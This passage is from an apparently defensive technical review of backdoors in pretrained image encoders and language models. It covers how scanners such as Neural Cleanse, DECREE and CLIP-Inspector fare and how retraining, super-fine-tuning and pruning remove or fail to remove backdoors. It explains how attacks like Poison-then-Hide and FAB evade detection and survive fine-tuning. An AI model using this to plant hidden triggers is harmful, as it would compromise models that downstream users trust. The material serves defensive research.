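Neural Cleanse and DECREE both search for small patterns, but a trigger can be large if it is faint enough. Jin and colleagues used a trigger that covers the whole image and changes each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. They ran both methods on five backdoored encoders as an attacker would publish them, five students fine-tuned from backdoored encoders, and ten clean models.

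DECREE flagged none of the twenty. Neural Cleanse flagged one student, probably by luck, since the real target was not among the five labels it ranked most suspicious.

Neural Cleanse could hardly have found the backdoor in the published encoders, because the trigger had almost no effect before fine-tuning. It also failed on the students, where the trigger did work. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It argues that penalising the size of the mask pushes a search towards a few pixels with extreme values, which cannot reproduce a faint pattern spread across the image. Feng and colleagues had already warned that DECREE might miss triggers of this kind. According to the survey by Abbasi and colleagues, trigger reconstruction works on patches that an attacker reuses from image to image but struggles with backdoors inherited from pretrained encoders.

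Jin and colleagues' settings may also have contributed. Their version of Neural Cleanse stopped searching for a label once the model's average confidence in it reached 99%, possibly before the mask had shrunk as far as it could. They also kept the weight on mask size fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search. They penalised differences between neighbouring mask values in both methods, which favours compact patches. Better settings might not have helped much against a trigger that covers everything, but these results do not show the best either method can do.

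Jindal and colleagues reverse the approach. Neural Cleanse fixes how well a pattern must work and compares the sizes of the patterns it finds. CLIP-Inspector, their method, fixes the strength of the pattern and compares how well each one works. The pattern, δ, may cover the whole image but may change no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255. For each candidate label c, the search maximises the average of

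l_c(x + δ) − max l_k(x + δ), over all labels k other than c

where l_c is the model's score for label c. In other words, it tries to make c beat its strongest rival by as much as possible. The defender then measures how often the pattern sends new images to c and combines this with how easily the search succeeded. If one label's result is at least two standard deviations above the average for the model's labels, the method flags the model. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to the user's task.

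Jindal and colleagues considered a different attacker, a service that a company pays to adapt CLIP to its task by prompt tuning. The service leaves CLIP's encoders clean and hides the backdoor in a small added network that adjusts the text prompts to suit each image. They used four attacks to build 40 models with this kind of backdoor, and also built ten clean models. Their detector, CLIP-Inspector, flagged 38 of the backdoored models and one of the clean ones. All three errors were on datasets where the models often confused the classes. On the same 50 models, Neural Cleanse identified the real target in only four and wrongly flagged 140 other labels.

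CLIP-Inspector also reliably detected backdoors from an attack designed to defeat it, in which the model is trained to respond to the exact trigger and ignore close approximations. This training lowered the attack's average success rate from 98% to 64%. In a further test with three triggers, the unchanged method found backdoors in CLIP's image encoder. That test is closer to the situation of someone who downloads a teacher model.

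Jin and colleagues adapted the method to full fine-tuning, and their version flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP students. They describe the method as specific to CLIP, although the search itself needs only a score for each label, which any classifier provides. Both teams tested it only on CLIP, so there is no evidence yet that it would work on a ResNet-50.

### False alarms

A scanner's usefulness also depends on how often it flags a clean model.

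| Method | Tested by | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Wang and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| DECREE | Feng and colleagues | 330 of 333 | 2 of 111 |
| CLIP-Inspector | Jindal and colleagues | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | Jin and colleagues, on students | 1 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| DECREE | Jin and colleagues, on students | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
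| CLIP-Inspector | Jin and colleagues, on students | 5 of 5 | None reported |

Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor. If a scanner caught 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, as CLIP-Inspector did in its original test, only about 9% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. With DECREE's original rates, about 36% would. An alarm from either scanner would justify inspecting the model further or choosing a different teacher, but it would not show that someone had tampered with the model.

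These rates are uncertain because most of the samples are small. If a scanner raises no alarm on ten clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Jin and colleagues report no results for CLIP-Inspector on clean models that were fully fine-tuned. Its five correct detections on fully fine-tuned students would mean much less if it also flagged clean ones.

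A defender can reduce this uncertainty by scanning a few students fine-tuned from other teachers on the same data. If their scores are similar to the suspect student's, an alarm on the suspect is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Repairing a model with the recovered pattern

A recovered pattern can also help repair the model. The defender adds the pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the pattern. The pattern has to affect the model in a similar way to the real trigger, but it does not have to look like it. Wang and colleagues found that recovered patterns and real triggers activated the same neurons near the end of the network. But in the two face recognisers where the patterns did not match the triggers, the patterns activated those neurons only about half as strongly as the triggers did.

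Jindal and colleagues repaired their prompt-tuned models in this way, using a small set of labelled images. The average ASR over five attacks fell from 84.4% to 6.1%, while average clean accuracy barely changed, from 80.6% to 80.8%. When Jin and colleagues applied the repair to their CLIP students, the ASR fell to 2.15% and accuracy was 95.07%. Without the repair, students of this kind had an ASR of about 60% and an accuracy of 95.10%. An ASR of 2.15% is no higher than the base rate for 45 classes, so the repair removed the trigger's entire measurable effect with almost no loss of accuracy.

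MARTINI, which repairs a model in much the same way, did far worse in Jin and colleagues' test on ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 92.21% to 61.97%, while ASR went from 99.51% to 99.85%. One likely reason is that the reconstructed images did not affect the model as the real trigger did, so the training damaged what the model had learned about ordinary images and left the backdoor in place. Since MARTINI and CLIP-Inspector ran on different kinds of network, the gap between their results may be due as much to the network as to the method.

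It is also unclear which model Jin and colleagues tried to repair with MARTINI. Their appendix describes it as a fine-tuned ResNet-50, but its accuracy and ASR before the repair are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for the poisoned model before the attacker conceals the backdoor. If they ran MARTINI on that model, the backdoor was stronger than the one in the fine-tuned students, whose ASR was 87%. The result would still be evidence against the method, but it would not show how much accuracy a user would lose. Jin and colleagues also trained the model further on clean data afterwards, as discussed in the section on whether a removed backdoor comes back.

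A defender who doesn't have the real trigger has trouble confirming that a repair has worked. Testing the repaired model with the recovered pattern proves little, because the repair trained the model to ignore that pattern. Rerunning the search from scratch is a better check. If it finds a new pattern that works unusually well for the same label, the backdoor has probably survived. If it finds nothing, the backdoor may be gone or may now be of a kind that the search cannot find.

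### Why no search can guarantee detection

Better searches will probably find more backdoors, but two theoretical results suggest that no search can find them all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves both under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

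The first result applies to every kind of model, but it assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and see outputs. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key sign messages with signatures that others can check but not forge. The backdoored model behaves differently only when the input contains a valid signature. To find such an input, a defender would have to forge a signature. Having the model's weights would not make forgery easier, so trigger inversion would fail too, although someone who examined the weights might notice that the network checks signatures.

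The second result applies to a defender who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It covers only certain learning algorithms that use random features, in which training adjusts only what follows a fixed random transformation of the input. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly.

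Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proofs support a narrower claim for someone who has downloaded a teacher. That person has the weights, so the first result does not rule out finding something suspicious in them. The second does not cover networks such as VGG-Face, ResNet-50 or CLIP, whose features are learned rather than random. The proofs do rule out a scanner that works on every model and against every attacker, so a scan that finds nothing cannot prove that a teacher is clean.

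The attacks of 2019 and 2026 avoided detection without cryptography. The latent backdoor went undetected in the teacher because a label was missing, and a faint trigger defeated two searches designed for small patches. A defender can still remove an undetected backdoor by retraining the layers that might contain it.

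## Choosing how many layers to retrain

Yao and colleagues tested four defences against the latent backdoor in 2019, and only multi-layer tuning worked. This means retraining more of the teacher's layers than its publisher recommends. The user doesn't have to find the trigger, know the target class or even establish that there is a backdoor. However, retraining more layers can reduce accuracy, especially when the user has little training data.

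### The 2019 result

The test used the 65-person face recogniser, with the backdoor at layer 14 of 16. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the student repeatedly on the same photographs, changing only the number of frozen layers, from 15 down to none. The attack success rate was 100% when they retrained only the last one or two layers, and fell to 0% when they retrained any layer before the 14th. The base rate was about 1.5%, so the trigger no longer had a measurable effect.

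The backdoor depends on the frozen layers giving a triggered image nearly the same features as a genuine photograph of the target. If the user retrains those layers, nothing in the training preserves this match. The user has no triggered images, so the training loss doesn't depend on it.

That explains why the match could weaken, but it broke completely, probably because it was fragile. In the traffic-sign task, Yao and colleagues compared their optimised trigger with 100 random patterns, and the random patterns had an ASR below 20%. The backdoor therefore seems to need a close match between one pattern and one set of weights, and fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. This explanation is an inference, because Yao and colleagues did not measure the features after retraining.

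### Why accuracy fell

Accuracy on clean photographs fell as Yao and colleagues retrained more layers. They don't give the accuracy at each depth, but the student model with 14 frozen layers was 91.8% accurate and the accuracy axis of their graph starts at 80%, so the largest loss was probably less than 12 percentage points.

They attribute the loss to overfitting. The student had about 6,000 training images however many layers they retrained, while the number of weights to fit grew enormously. The sizes of the layers in the standard 16-layer VGG design show by how much:

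| Layers retrained | Weights that can change |
|---|---|
| 15 and 16 | About 17 million |
| 14 to 16 | About 120 million |
| All 16 | About 135 million |

Layer 14 accounts for most of the increase because it connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs. The 13 convolutional layers below it have only about 15 million weights in total, but they contain features that the teacher learned from 2.6 million photographs. Retraining these layers on 6,000 photographs can replace general features with ones that suit only the new photographs.

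Retraining more layers can raise accuracy. In the iris task, a student built from a clean teacher was 90.4% accurate when Yao and colleagues retrained only the last layer and 94.4% accurate when they retrained the last two. When the teacher had a backdoor at layer 14, the same change raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.0%. On faces it made almost no difference. The iris student probably gained more because its teacher was a face recogniser, and irises are a very different kind of image. Layer 14 was still frozen when the last two layers were retrained, so the ASR stayed at 100%.

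A user can't assume that the publisher's recommended retraining depth gives the best accuracy. Measuring accuracy at several depths requires only clean images held out of training.

### Estimating how deep to go

Full fine-tuning is the safest choice against a latent backdoor, because the user doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, but it needs the most data. As a compromise, Yao and colleagues suggest estimating the earliest layer that a practical attacker could use and retraining from about there. They propose two ways to make the estimate.

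A quicker way to choose is to look at the teacher's architecture. In experiments, the attack worked well only when it targeted a layer at about the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers, or later. That boundary was layer 3 of 4 for digits, 6 of 8 for traffic signs, and 14 of 16 for faces and irises. Earlier convolutional layers output far more numbers, around 25,000 in VGG-Face, and the attacker's optimisation often failed to match so many at once. For a network of similar design, the boundary is a reasonable first estimate of where to start retraining.

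The more systematic way is to simulate the attack. The defender takes a copy of the downloaded teacher, tries to plant a latent backdoor at one layer after another, and notes the earliest layer at which it works. Li describes an attacker using much the same search to find the earliest layer that reaches a minimum acceptable ASR. The defender doesn't need much data. In the face task, four photographs of each non-target person were enough for an ASR of 100%.

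The paper's instructions for the next step are misleading. Yao and colleagues tell the user to find the earliest possible layer and then "fine-tune the layers after that". If the estimate is layer 14, a user who follows this literally would freeze layers 1 to 14 and retrain layers 15 and 16, but the attack succeeded every time in that setting. In the slides of their talk, they correctly state that the retrained layers must include the one the attacker chose.

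The slides and the paper differ slightly on whether retraining layer 14 and the layers above it would have been enough. The slides imply that it would, while the paper reports an ASR of 0% when training changes a layer earlier than 14. Starting one layer before the estimate satisfies both. If the estimate is layer k, the user would freeze at most the first k − 2 layers. For the face recogniser, that means freezing no more than 12 layers and retraining layers 13 to 16.

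The procedure's main weakness is that it measures the defender's capabilities but not the attacker's. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that against a better-equipped attacker, the user might have to retrain every layer. If an attacker managed to use layer 10, retraining only layers 13 to 16 would leave the backdoor intact, and the student's accuracy on clean images would not reveal it.

The estimate is therefore better used as a minimum. A user can keep unfreezing and retraining earlier layers as long as accuracy on held-out images stays acceptable. Each additional layer covers one more place where the attacker might have put the backdoor.

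### Full fine-tuning against newer attacks

Yao and colleagues assumed that users of transfer learning would rarely have enough data to retrain every layer. That is less often true now, and Jin and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as common for encoders of moderate size. They tested several attacks against it on aerial scenes (the RESISC dataset), including the latent backdoor, their own Poison-then-Hide, Hibernated Backdoor (a 2022 attack designed to become active during fine-tuning) and FAB (a 2025 attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues applied to images).

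| Attack | ResNet-50 clean accuracy | ResNet-50 ASR | CLIP clean accuracy | CLIP ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor (2019) | 92.46% | 2.26% | 93.10% | 1.88% |
| Hibernated Backdoor (2022) | 93.08% | 12.30% | 94.96% | 2.10% |
| FAB (2025) | 92.98% | 22.40% | 91.61% | 2.01% |
| Poison-then-Hide (2026) | 92.87% | 87.05% | 95.10% | 60.41% |

Compared with the base rate of about 2.2%, the latent backdoor had no effect on either network, and the two intermediate attacks worked only some of the time, and only on ResNet-50. A fifth attack, NeuBA, tries to cause any wrong answer instead of a chosen one. It also failed on ResNet-50, where the student misclassified 7.46% of images with the trigger and 7.43% without it.

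The result for the latent backdoor is weaker evidence than the 2019 test because Jin and colleagues do not report how well the backdoor worked on RESISC with the relevant layers frozen. Fine-tuning may have removed a working backdoor, or the backdoor may never have worked on this teacher and task. The 2019 test rules out the second explanation for its own result, because the same backdoor had an ASR of 100% until Yao and colleagues retrained the layers containing it.

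Full fine-tuning seems to have reduced accuracy very little here. Jin and colleagues list about 19,000 training images for RESISC, or roughly 420 per class, compared with about 90 per person in the face task. They kept the attacker's images separate from the user's, so the user may have had fewer than 420 per class. All eight students in the table were more than 91% accurate, which suggests that they did not overfit severely. The exact effect on accuracy is unknown because there was no student with frozen layers for comparison. Full fine-tuning may even have improved accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning a whole encoder gave better accuracy than training only the classifier on top.

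Full fine-tuning on a larger dataset no longer guarantees that a backdoor is gone. It removed the latent backdoor in 2019 but leaves Poison-then-Hide largely intact.

Even more training data did not help. Jin and colleagues trained students to read photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) on about 600,000 images, while the attacker had only 3,000. The students were 97.59% accurate, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.29%. With ten classes, roughly 10 to 16 points of that would be the base rate, but the trigger still controlled a large share of the answers.

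### Why the backdoor can survive when every layer changes

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but it doesn't guarantee that any weight will change much. Jin and colleagues give a bound on how far the weights can move:

‖θ_T − θ_0‖ ≤ (γ / L) · ((1 + ηL)^T − 1)

Here θ_0 is the weights at the start of fine-tuning, θ_T is the weights after T training steps, and the left side is the distance between them. η is the learning rate, γ is the size of the gradient at the start, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights change. When ηLT is small, the right side is roughly γηT, so a user who trains for few steps at a low learning rate ends up close to the model they downloaded.

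The bound applies to plain gradient descent, and only while the weights stay in the region where L is valid. Jin and colleagues say the bound does not explain why fine-tuning activates their backdoor. It does show that "retraining all the layers" can mean anything from adjusting the network slightly to producing a nearly new one.

Experiments by Jin and colleagues indicate that the attack succeeds because the attacker optimises the trigger against several simulated students, so the trigger has already worked on models that went through clean fine-tuning. When they used random noise, a wave pattern or the 2019 trigger instead, fine-tuning largely erased the backdoor, even when it was strong in the poisoned encoder. An attack based on a single simulated student was unreliable, and using more than about five brought little further benefit.

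There is a little evidence that a backdoor can survive even when the user trains in a way that the attacker did not simulate. In one run, the simulated students used different methods from the user's, such as training only the last layer or only some of the weights. The real student still had an ASR of 58.09% and was 97.46% accurate. ASR fell to 25.75% when the attacker simulated the user's training badly, by training the simulated students for only 250 steps.

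### Where the 2026 attack fails

The attack still works when the attacker's images differ moderately from the user's. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor using RESISC images, then fine-tuned the encoder on UC Merced, whose aerial scenes are generally brighter and composed differently. Both datasets include the target class, "parking lot". The flip rate was 87.46% with ResNet-50, 48.91% with CLIP and 39.74% with DINOv2, another self-supervised encoder. The latent backdoor's flip rate stayed below 1% on all three.

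The trigger failed when the visual style changed greatly, as when the user fine-tuned the house-number encoder on handwritten digits. Most of that failure came from the different look of the images rather than from retraining. Jin and colleagues took students fine-tuned on house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits without further training. The trigger's flip rate fell from 45.22% on house numbers to 1.07% on the digits, while the students still read 89.18% of the digits correctly.

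This limits which users are at risk, but users can't choose it as a defence. Their task determines what their images look like, and they usually pick a teacher because it suits those images.

The backdoor can also disappear if the user happens to train on the images that the attacker poisoned. Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labelled copies of some of the attacker's 919 poisoned images:

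| Share of poisoned images with a clean copy in the user's data | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.65% | 85.86% |
| 25% | 46.66% | 85.23% |
| 50% | 49.67% | 85.60% |
| 75% | 7.22% | 86.37% |
| 100% | 0.00% | 83.64% |

The middle rows are averages of runs that varied widely, so only the last two rows show reliable suppression. One possible explanation is that the trigger is so faint that a poisoned image is almost identical to its clean copy. Training the model to label the clean copy correctly would then also affect how it classifies the poisoned version.

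This suggests adding public datasets for the same task to the training data, since an attacker is likely to use public images. But another of the paper's experiments, on house numbers, casts doubt on that idea. The user's data included every image the attacker had worked from, yet the trigger still flipped 45% of answers. The user had about 600,000 images, so the clean copies made up a small part of each round of training. They may need to be a large share of the data to have any effect, and a user cannot arrange that without knowing which images the attacker poisoned.

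### Retraining a small number of added weights

Users increasingly adapt large models without changing most of the original weights. The best-known method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a layer's weight matrix, W, and trains a correction made by multiplying two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 512 × 512, B is 512 × 8 and A is 8 × 512, then W contains 262,144 weights, while B and A together contain 8,192. The user trains about 3% as many weights, which saves memory and can reduce overfitting. The 8 is the rank of the correction, and a lower rank allows fewer kinds of change to the layer.

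Jin and colleagues ran their attack once against a user who adapted a ResNet-18 encoder to recognise house numbers with LoRA. The user trained 291,554 of about 11.5 million weights, or 2.54%. The attack success rate was 54.98% and clean accuracy was 96.21%. With full fine-tuning on the same task, the averages were 54.10% and 97.37%. The backdoor was therefore about as effective with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

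This result comes from a single run with one small network, and it might differ with another rank or a larger encoder. The run also doesn't show how LoRA affects a latent backdoor. LoRA can change the output of every layer to which the user adds a correction, so Lemma 1 no longer guarantees that the backdoor will survive. But the corrections are restricted and may not disturb the match between the trigger and the target's features. Until someone tests this, a user who is worried about a latent backdoor should not treat LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning.

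### Using a high, varying learning rate

If gentle fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place because the weights stay close to their starting values, larger training steps might remove it. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) supports this idea for ordinary backdoors. It tracked four backdoored models during fine-tuning on clean data and found that, for every attack except BadNets, the model kept responding to the trigger. Moving the weights further weakened the backdoors while preserving clean accuracy.

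Sha and colleagues increase that distance by varying the learning rate. They found that a high rate removed backdoors quickly but damaged accuracy, while a low rate preserved accuracy and the backdoor. Their method, super-fine-tuning, alternates between the two. In each cycle, the rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, then falls back to 0.0003. After about ten passes through the data, the peak drops to 0.001 so that the rest of the training can recover accuracy.

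They tested the method on students whose teachers contained ordinary backdoors. One teacher had learned to sort small photographs into 100 classes and contained a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 94.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning of every layer on a ten-class task left the ASR at 22.1% after 100 passes. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6%, about the base rate, within three passes, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Against another attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, the student was also more accurate after 100 passes of super-fine-tuning (93.7%) than after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning (89.8%).

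The method reduces accuracy more when clean data is scarce. Sha and colleagues examined this on models that kept their original classes, where backdoors are harder to remove. The Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the image, had an ASR of 99.8% on CIFAR-10. Super-fine-tuning with all the training data reduced it to 8.1%. The method still worked with a fifth of the data, but with a tenth, or 5,000 images, the ASR was 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 usually fixed this, but on CIFAR-10 it also reduced the model's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A user with a dataset the size of the 2019 face task might see a similar loss.

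Li independently reached a similar conclusion, using small networks that users updated repeatedly with clean data. A constant learning rate of 0.5 removed the backdoors, but after 15 updates accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on handwritten digits and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 and then lowering it to zero during each update kept accuracy at 99% on digits and 91% on CIFAR-10, and no backdoor survived more than one update. However, Li counted any backdoor with an ASR of 50% or less as removed.

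Li also proves that fine-tuning on clean data must eventually remove a backdoor, and does so fastest when the learning rate starts high and shrinks. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, so training ends up there wherever it begins. A deep network can have many sets of weights that fit the clean data equally well, and some of them may contain the backdoor. The theorem helps explain why a high learning rate is worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a deep network.

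There is little evidence on whether any of this works against inherited backdoors designed to survive transfer. Sha and colleagues tested one, BadEncoder, and ordinary full fine-tuning was enough. After one pass through the data, its attack success rate on a ten-class task fell from 99.8% to 12.7%, close to the base rate. They left out the 2019 latent backdoor because they considered it weak. A high learning rate would not help against that backdoor if the user froze the layers containing it, because frozen weights don't change.

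Super-fine-tuning might matter most against Poison-then-Hide, but Jin and colleagues did not include it among their seven defences. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the user trained for two passes at a learning rate of 0.0003, the lowest in Sha and colleagues' schedule, though rates are not strictly comparable between training algorithms. The 87% ASR on RESISC shows that the backdoor can survive a user's full fine-tuning, but not that it would survive every schedule. A defender with enough data could plant the published attack in a copy of a clean teacher and test a more aggressive schedule on it.

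### Inheriting fewer of the teacher's weights

A user can discard some of the teacher's weights instead of fine-tuning them. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned the last layer, the layers below it, or both. None of these choices reliably removed ordinary backdoors. The researchers then gave the last layer new random weights before training all the layers together, and discouraged those weights from returning to their old values.

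Users who build a student for new classes already replace the last layer, and they could replace earlier layers too. A user who suspected a latent backdoor at layer 14 could give layers 13 to 16 random weights and train them from scratch. This would destroy whatever the attacker had put in those layers, whereas fine-tuning only changes it. But it would also destroy everything useful the teacher had learned there, and the student would have to relearn it from a small dataset.

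ReMoS, a method published in 2022, chooses individual weights to retrain instead of whole layers. It runs the student's clean images through the teacher to see which neurons they activate, keeps the weights that seem relevant to the student's task and trains the rest from scratch. This should work best when a backdoor relies on neurons that clean images rarely activate, as in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network. It is less promising against Poison-then-Hide, in which the backdoor shares features with the user's likely task, because keeping the weights that matter to the task could also keep the backdoor.

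Training the whole network from scratch is the only option here that rules out an inherited backdoor, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. It doesn't protect against poisoned images in the user's own data, and it gives up the advantages of transfer learning. Li cites AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which took about an hour to fine-tune and more than six days to train from scratch. Faster hardware has reduced both times, but a user with 90 photographs per person would still be trying to replace features learned from 2.6 million photographs. Most such users would do better with a teacher from a more trustworthy source than with no teacher.

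### Text classifiers and language models

Text classifiers are often built like the image classifiers above, by adding a new classification layer to an encoder trained on a large amount of text, so the user again has to choose which layers to freeze and which to retrain. The numbers for image classifiers do not carry over, because the earliest layer an attacker could use depends on the architecture. The 2019 estimate relied on the boundary between convolutional and fully connected layers, which text encoders usually lack. A user would therefore have to simulate the attack or retrain every layer.

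People who fine-tune a language model that generates text normally keep its output layer, because the model still predicts words from the same vocabulary. An attacker can therefore link a trigger to a particular output before releasing the model, and doesn't face the missing-label problem that the latent backdoor was designed to solve. Many users also adapt these models with LoRA and leave nearly all of the original weights unchanged.

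FAB's attacker simulates fine-tuning while preparing a language model's weights, so that the backdoor becomes active once a user has fine-tuned the model. Jin and colleagues' tests of FAB on images are a poor guide to its strength on text, because FAB relies on the new task resembling the old one and their image tasks were deliberately different. That condition is much easier to meet in a language model, where the user may change the subject or style of the text but still trains the model to predict the next word. FAB's 2% attack success rate on CLIP is therefore not a sign that fine-tuning a downloaded language model will remove the backdoor.

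## Repairing the model by pruning or distillation

Retraining a model's layers may not change the weights that carry a backdoor. Pruning and distillation are meant to separate the backdoor from the rest of the model. Pruning removes neurons that seem unnecessary for processing ordinary images. Distillation trains a network to reproduce the model's behaviour on clean images, in the hope that the network will not also learn the response to the trigger.

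### How fine-pruning works

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, based a defence on that observation. It has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the model and record the average output of each neuron in a chosen layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring clean accuracy after each removal.
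3. Stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

A "neuron" in a convolutional layer here means a whole channel, a grid of numbers showing where one visual pattern occurs in the image. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because removing neurons there affects the network's behaviour more than removing them from earlier layers.

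The pruning method assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs do not use. A large network usually has more neurons than its task requires, and training on poisoned images can make the spare ones respond to the trigger. If the assumption is right, the first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the attack success rate (ASR) without reducing accuracy. Eventually the user starts removing neurons that clean images need, and accuracy drops. Without the trigger, the user can't tell when the backdoor is gone, so they stop pruning when accuracy reaches the lowest level they will accept.

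Fine-tuning without pruning can leave such a backdoor untouched. Most image networks use ReLU neurons, whose output is

a = max(0, w·h + b)

where h is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. If w·h + b is negative for every clean image, a is always zero, and a small change to w or b leaves it at zero. The loss on clean images therefore doesn't depend on w or b, and gradient descent has no reason to change them. The same is true of the weights that carry a to the next layer, because they multiply zero. Clean training can run for a long time without affecting a neuron that only the trigger activates.

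### Results on ordinary backdoors

Liu and colleagues reproduced three earlier attacks. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses for a model that recognised 1,283 faces, a noise pattern for one that recognised spoken digits, and a Post-it note for one that detected traffic signs. Any wrong answer counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack, so its success rate is the fraction of the model's accuracy lost when the note was present.

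Pruning alone worked fairly well. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer had been removed, then fell sharply while accuracy was still close to its original level. Pruning until accuracy had dropped by about 4% reduced ASR from 99% to zero for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

An attacker can defeat pruning by confining the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also activate and leaving the others idle as decoys. When this attack was tested on a face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the pruned layer were idle on both clean and triggered images. Pruning removed these first, and by the time the attack success rate fell, accuracy was already below 23%. In speech recognition, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier attack that wasn't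 designed to evade pruning.

Fine-tuning after pruning was much more effective against this attack. Clean inputs activated the neurons that held the backdoor, so training on clean data could change them.

| Task and attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning only | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
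| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues give a loss of 0.4% in their abstract, which matches the gap between the last speech model (98.6%) and the speech model with the ordinary backdoor (99.0%). Pruning made no difference to the face backdoor, which fine-tuning alone removed, but it made a large difference for speech and for the ordinary traffic-sign attack.

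These conditions favoured the defence because the user had received a complete network from the attacker, kept its classes and had clean data for the same task. The fine-tuning took a few minutes on the powerful graphics processors that Liu and colleagues used.

### Why pruning fails on a latent backdoor

A latent backdoor is designed to use neurons that clean images also use. In the example of the company's face recogniser, the coloured square produces Anna's features at layer 14, so the neurons in that layer that fire for the square are largely the ones that fire for Anna. Pruning them would stop the recogniser from recognising her. Pruning might still work in principle, because some neurons in earlier layers may respond only to the square and help turn it into Anna's features.

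When there are many classes, ranking neurons by average activity can also lead the user to remove neurons that matter for only one class. Suppose a neuron has an output of 6.5 for photographs of one employee and zero for everyone else. If the company has 65 employees with equal numbers of photographs, the neuron's average output is 0.1, which could place it among the least active in its layer. The user would then remove it early, although the recogniser depends on it to identify that employee.

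Yao and colleagues pruned their 65-person student model and then fine-tuned it on its own training data. The attack success rate began to fall only after they had removed 25% of the neurons, and clean accuracy collapsed. The 2018 backdoors lasted until far more of a layer was gone, but accuracy survived that pruning, so the delay does not explain why the defence failed here. Yao and colleagues also considered pruning the teacher before fine-tuning, and concluded that this would have no noticeable effect except perhaps to lower accuracy.

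It is slightly unclear how far accuracy fell. Yao and colleagues write in their text that it "reduces to below 11.5%", but in the graph's caption they describe a "significant reduction in model accuracy (11%)", which could mean that the student model lost 11 percentage points and was still about 81% accurate. Yao repeats the caption in his doctoral thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), without clarifying it.

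The wording is ambiguous, but accuracy is much more likely to have fallen to about 11% than by 11 points. Yao and colleagues contrast fine-pruning with blurring the input images, which reduced ASR faster than accuracy, and they rejected even blurring because it pushed accuracy below 65%. A loss of 11 points would also have been close to the largest loss from retraining more layers, which they considered an effective defence. In their talk slides, they list fine-pruning as a failure. The 11% figure probably describes the most heavily pruned model, and they do not give the accuracy at 25% pruning, where the backdoor started to weaken.

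The fine-tuning after pruning probably left the backdoored layers frozen. If it had changed them, the attack success rate should have dropped to zero even with very few neurons removed. Yao and colleagues don't specify which layers they retrained after pruning, but in their other experiment, retraining any layer before the 14th removed the backdoor without pruning, so a user willing to unfreeze the backdoored layers would not need to prune.

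### Pruning before or after fine-tuning

Poison-then-Hide is a harder case because it survives even when the user retrains every layer. Liu and colleagues recognised this possibility in 2018. Fine-tuning usually ends near the weights the attacker supplied, so fine-pruning would fail if those weights were close to a set that fits the clean data and still contains the backdoor. Liu and colleagues could not rule out such weights, and the success of Poison-then-Hide suggests that they exist.

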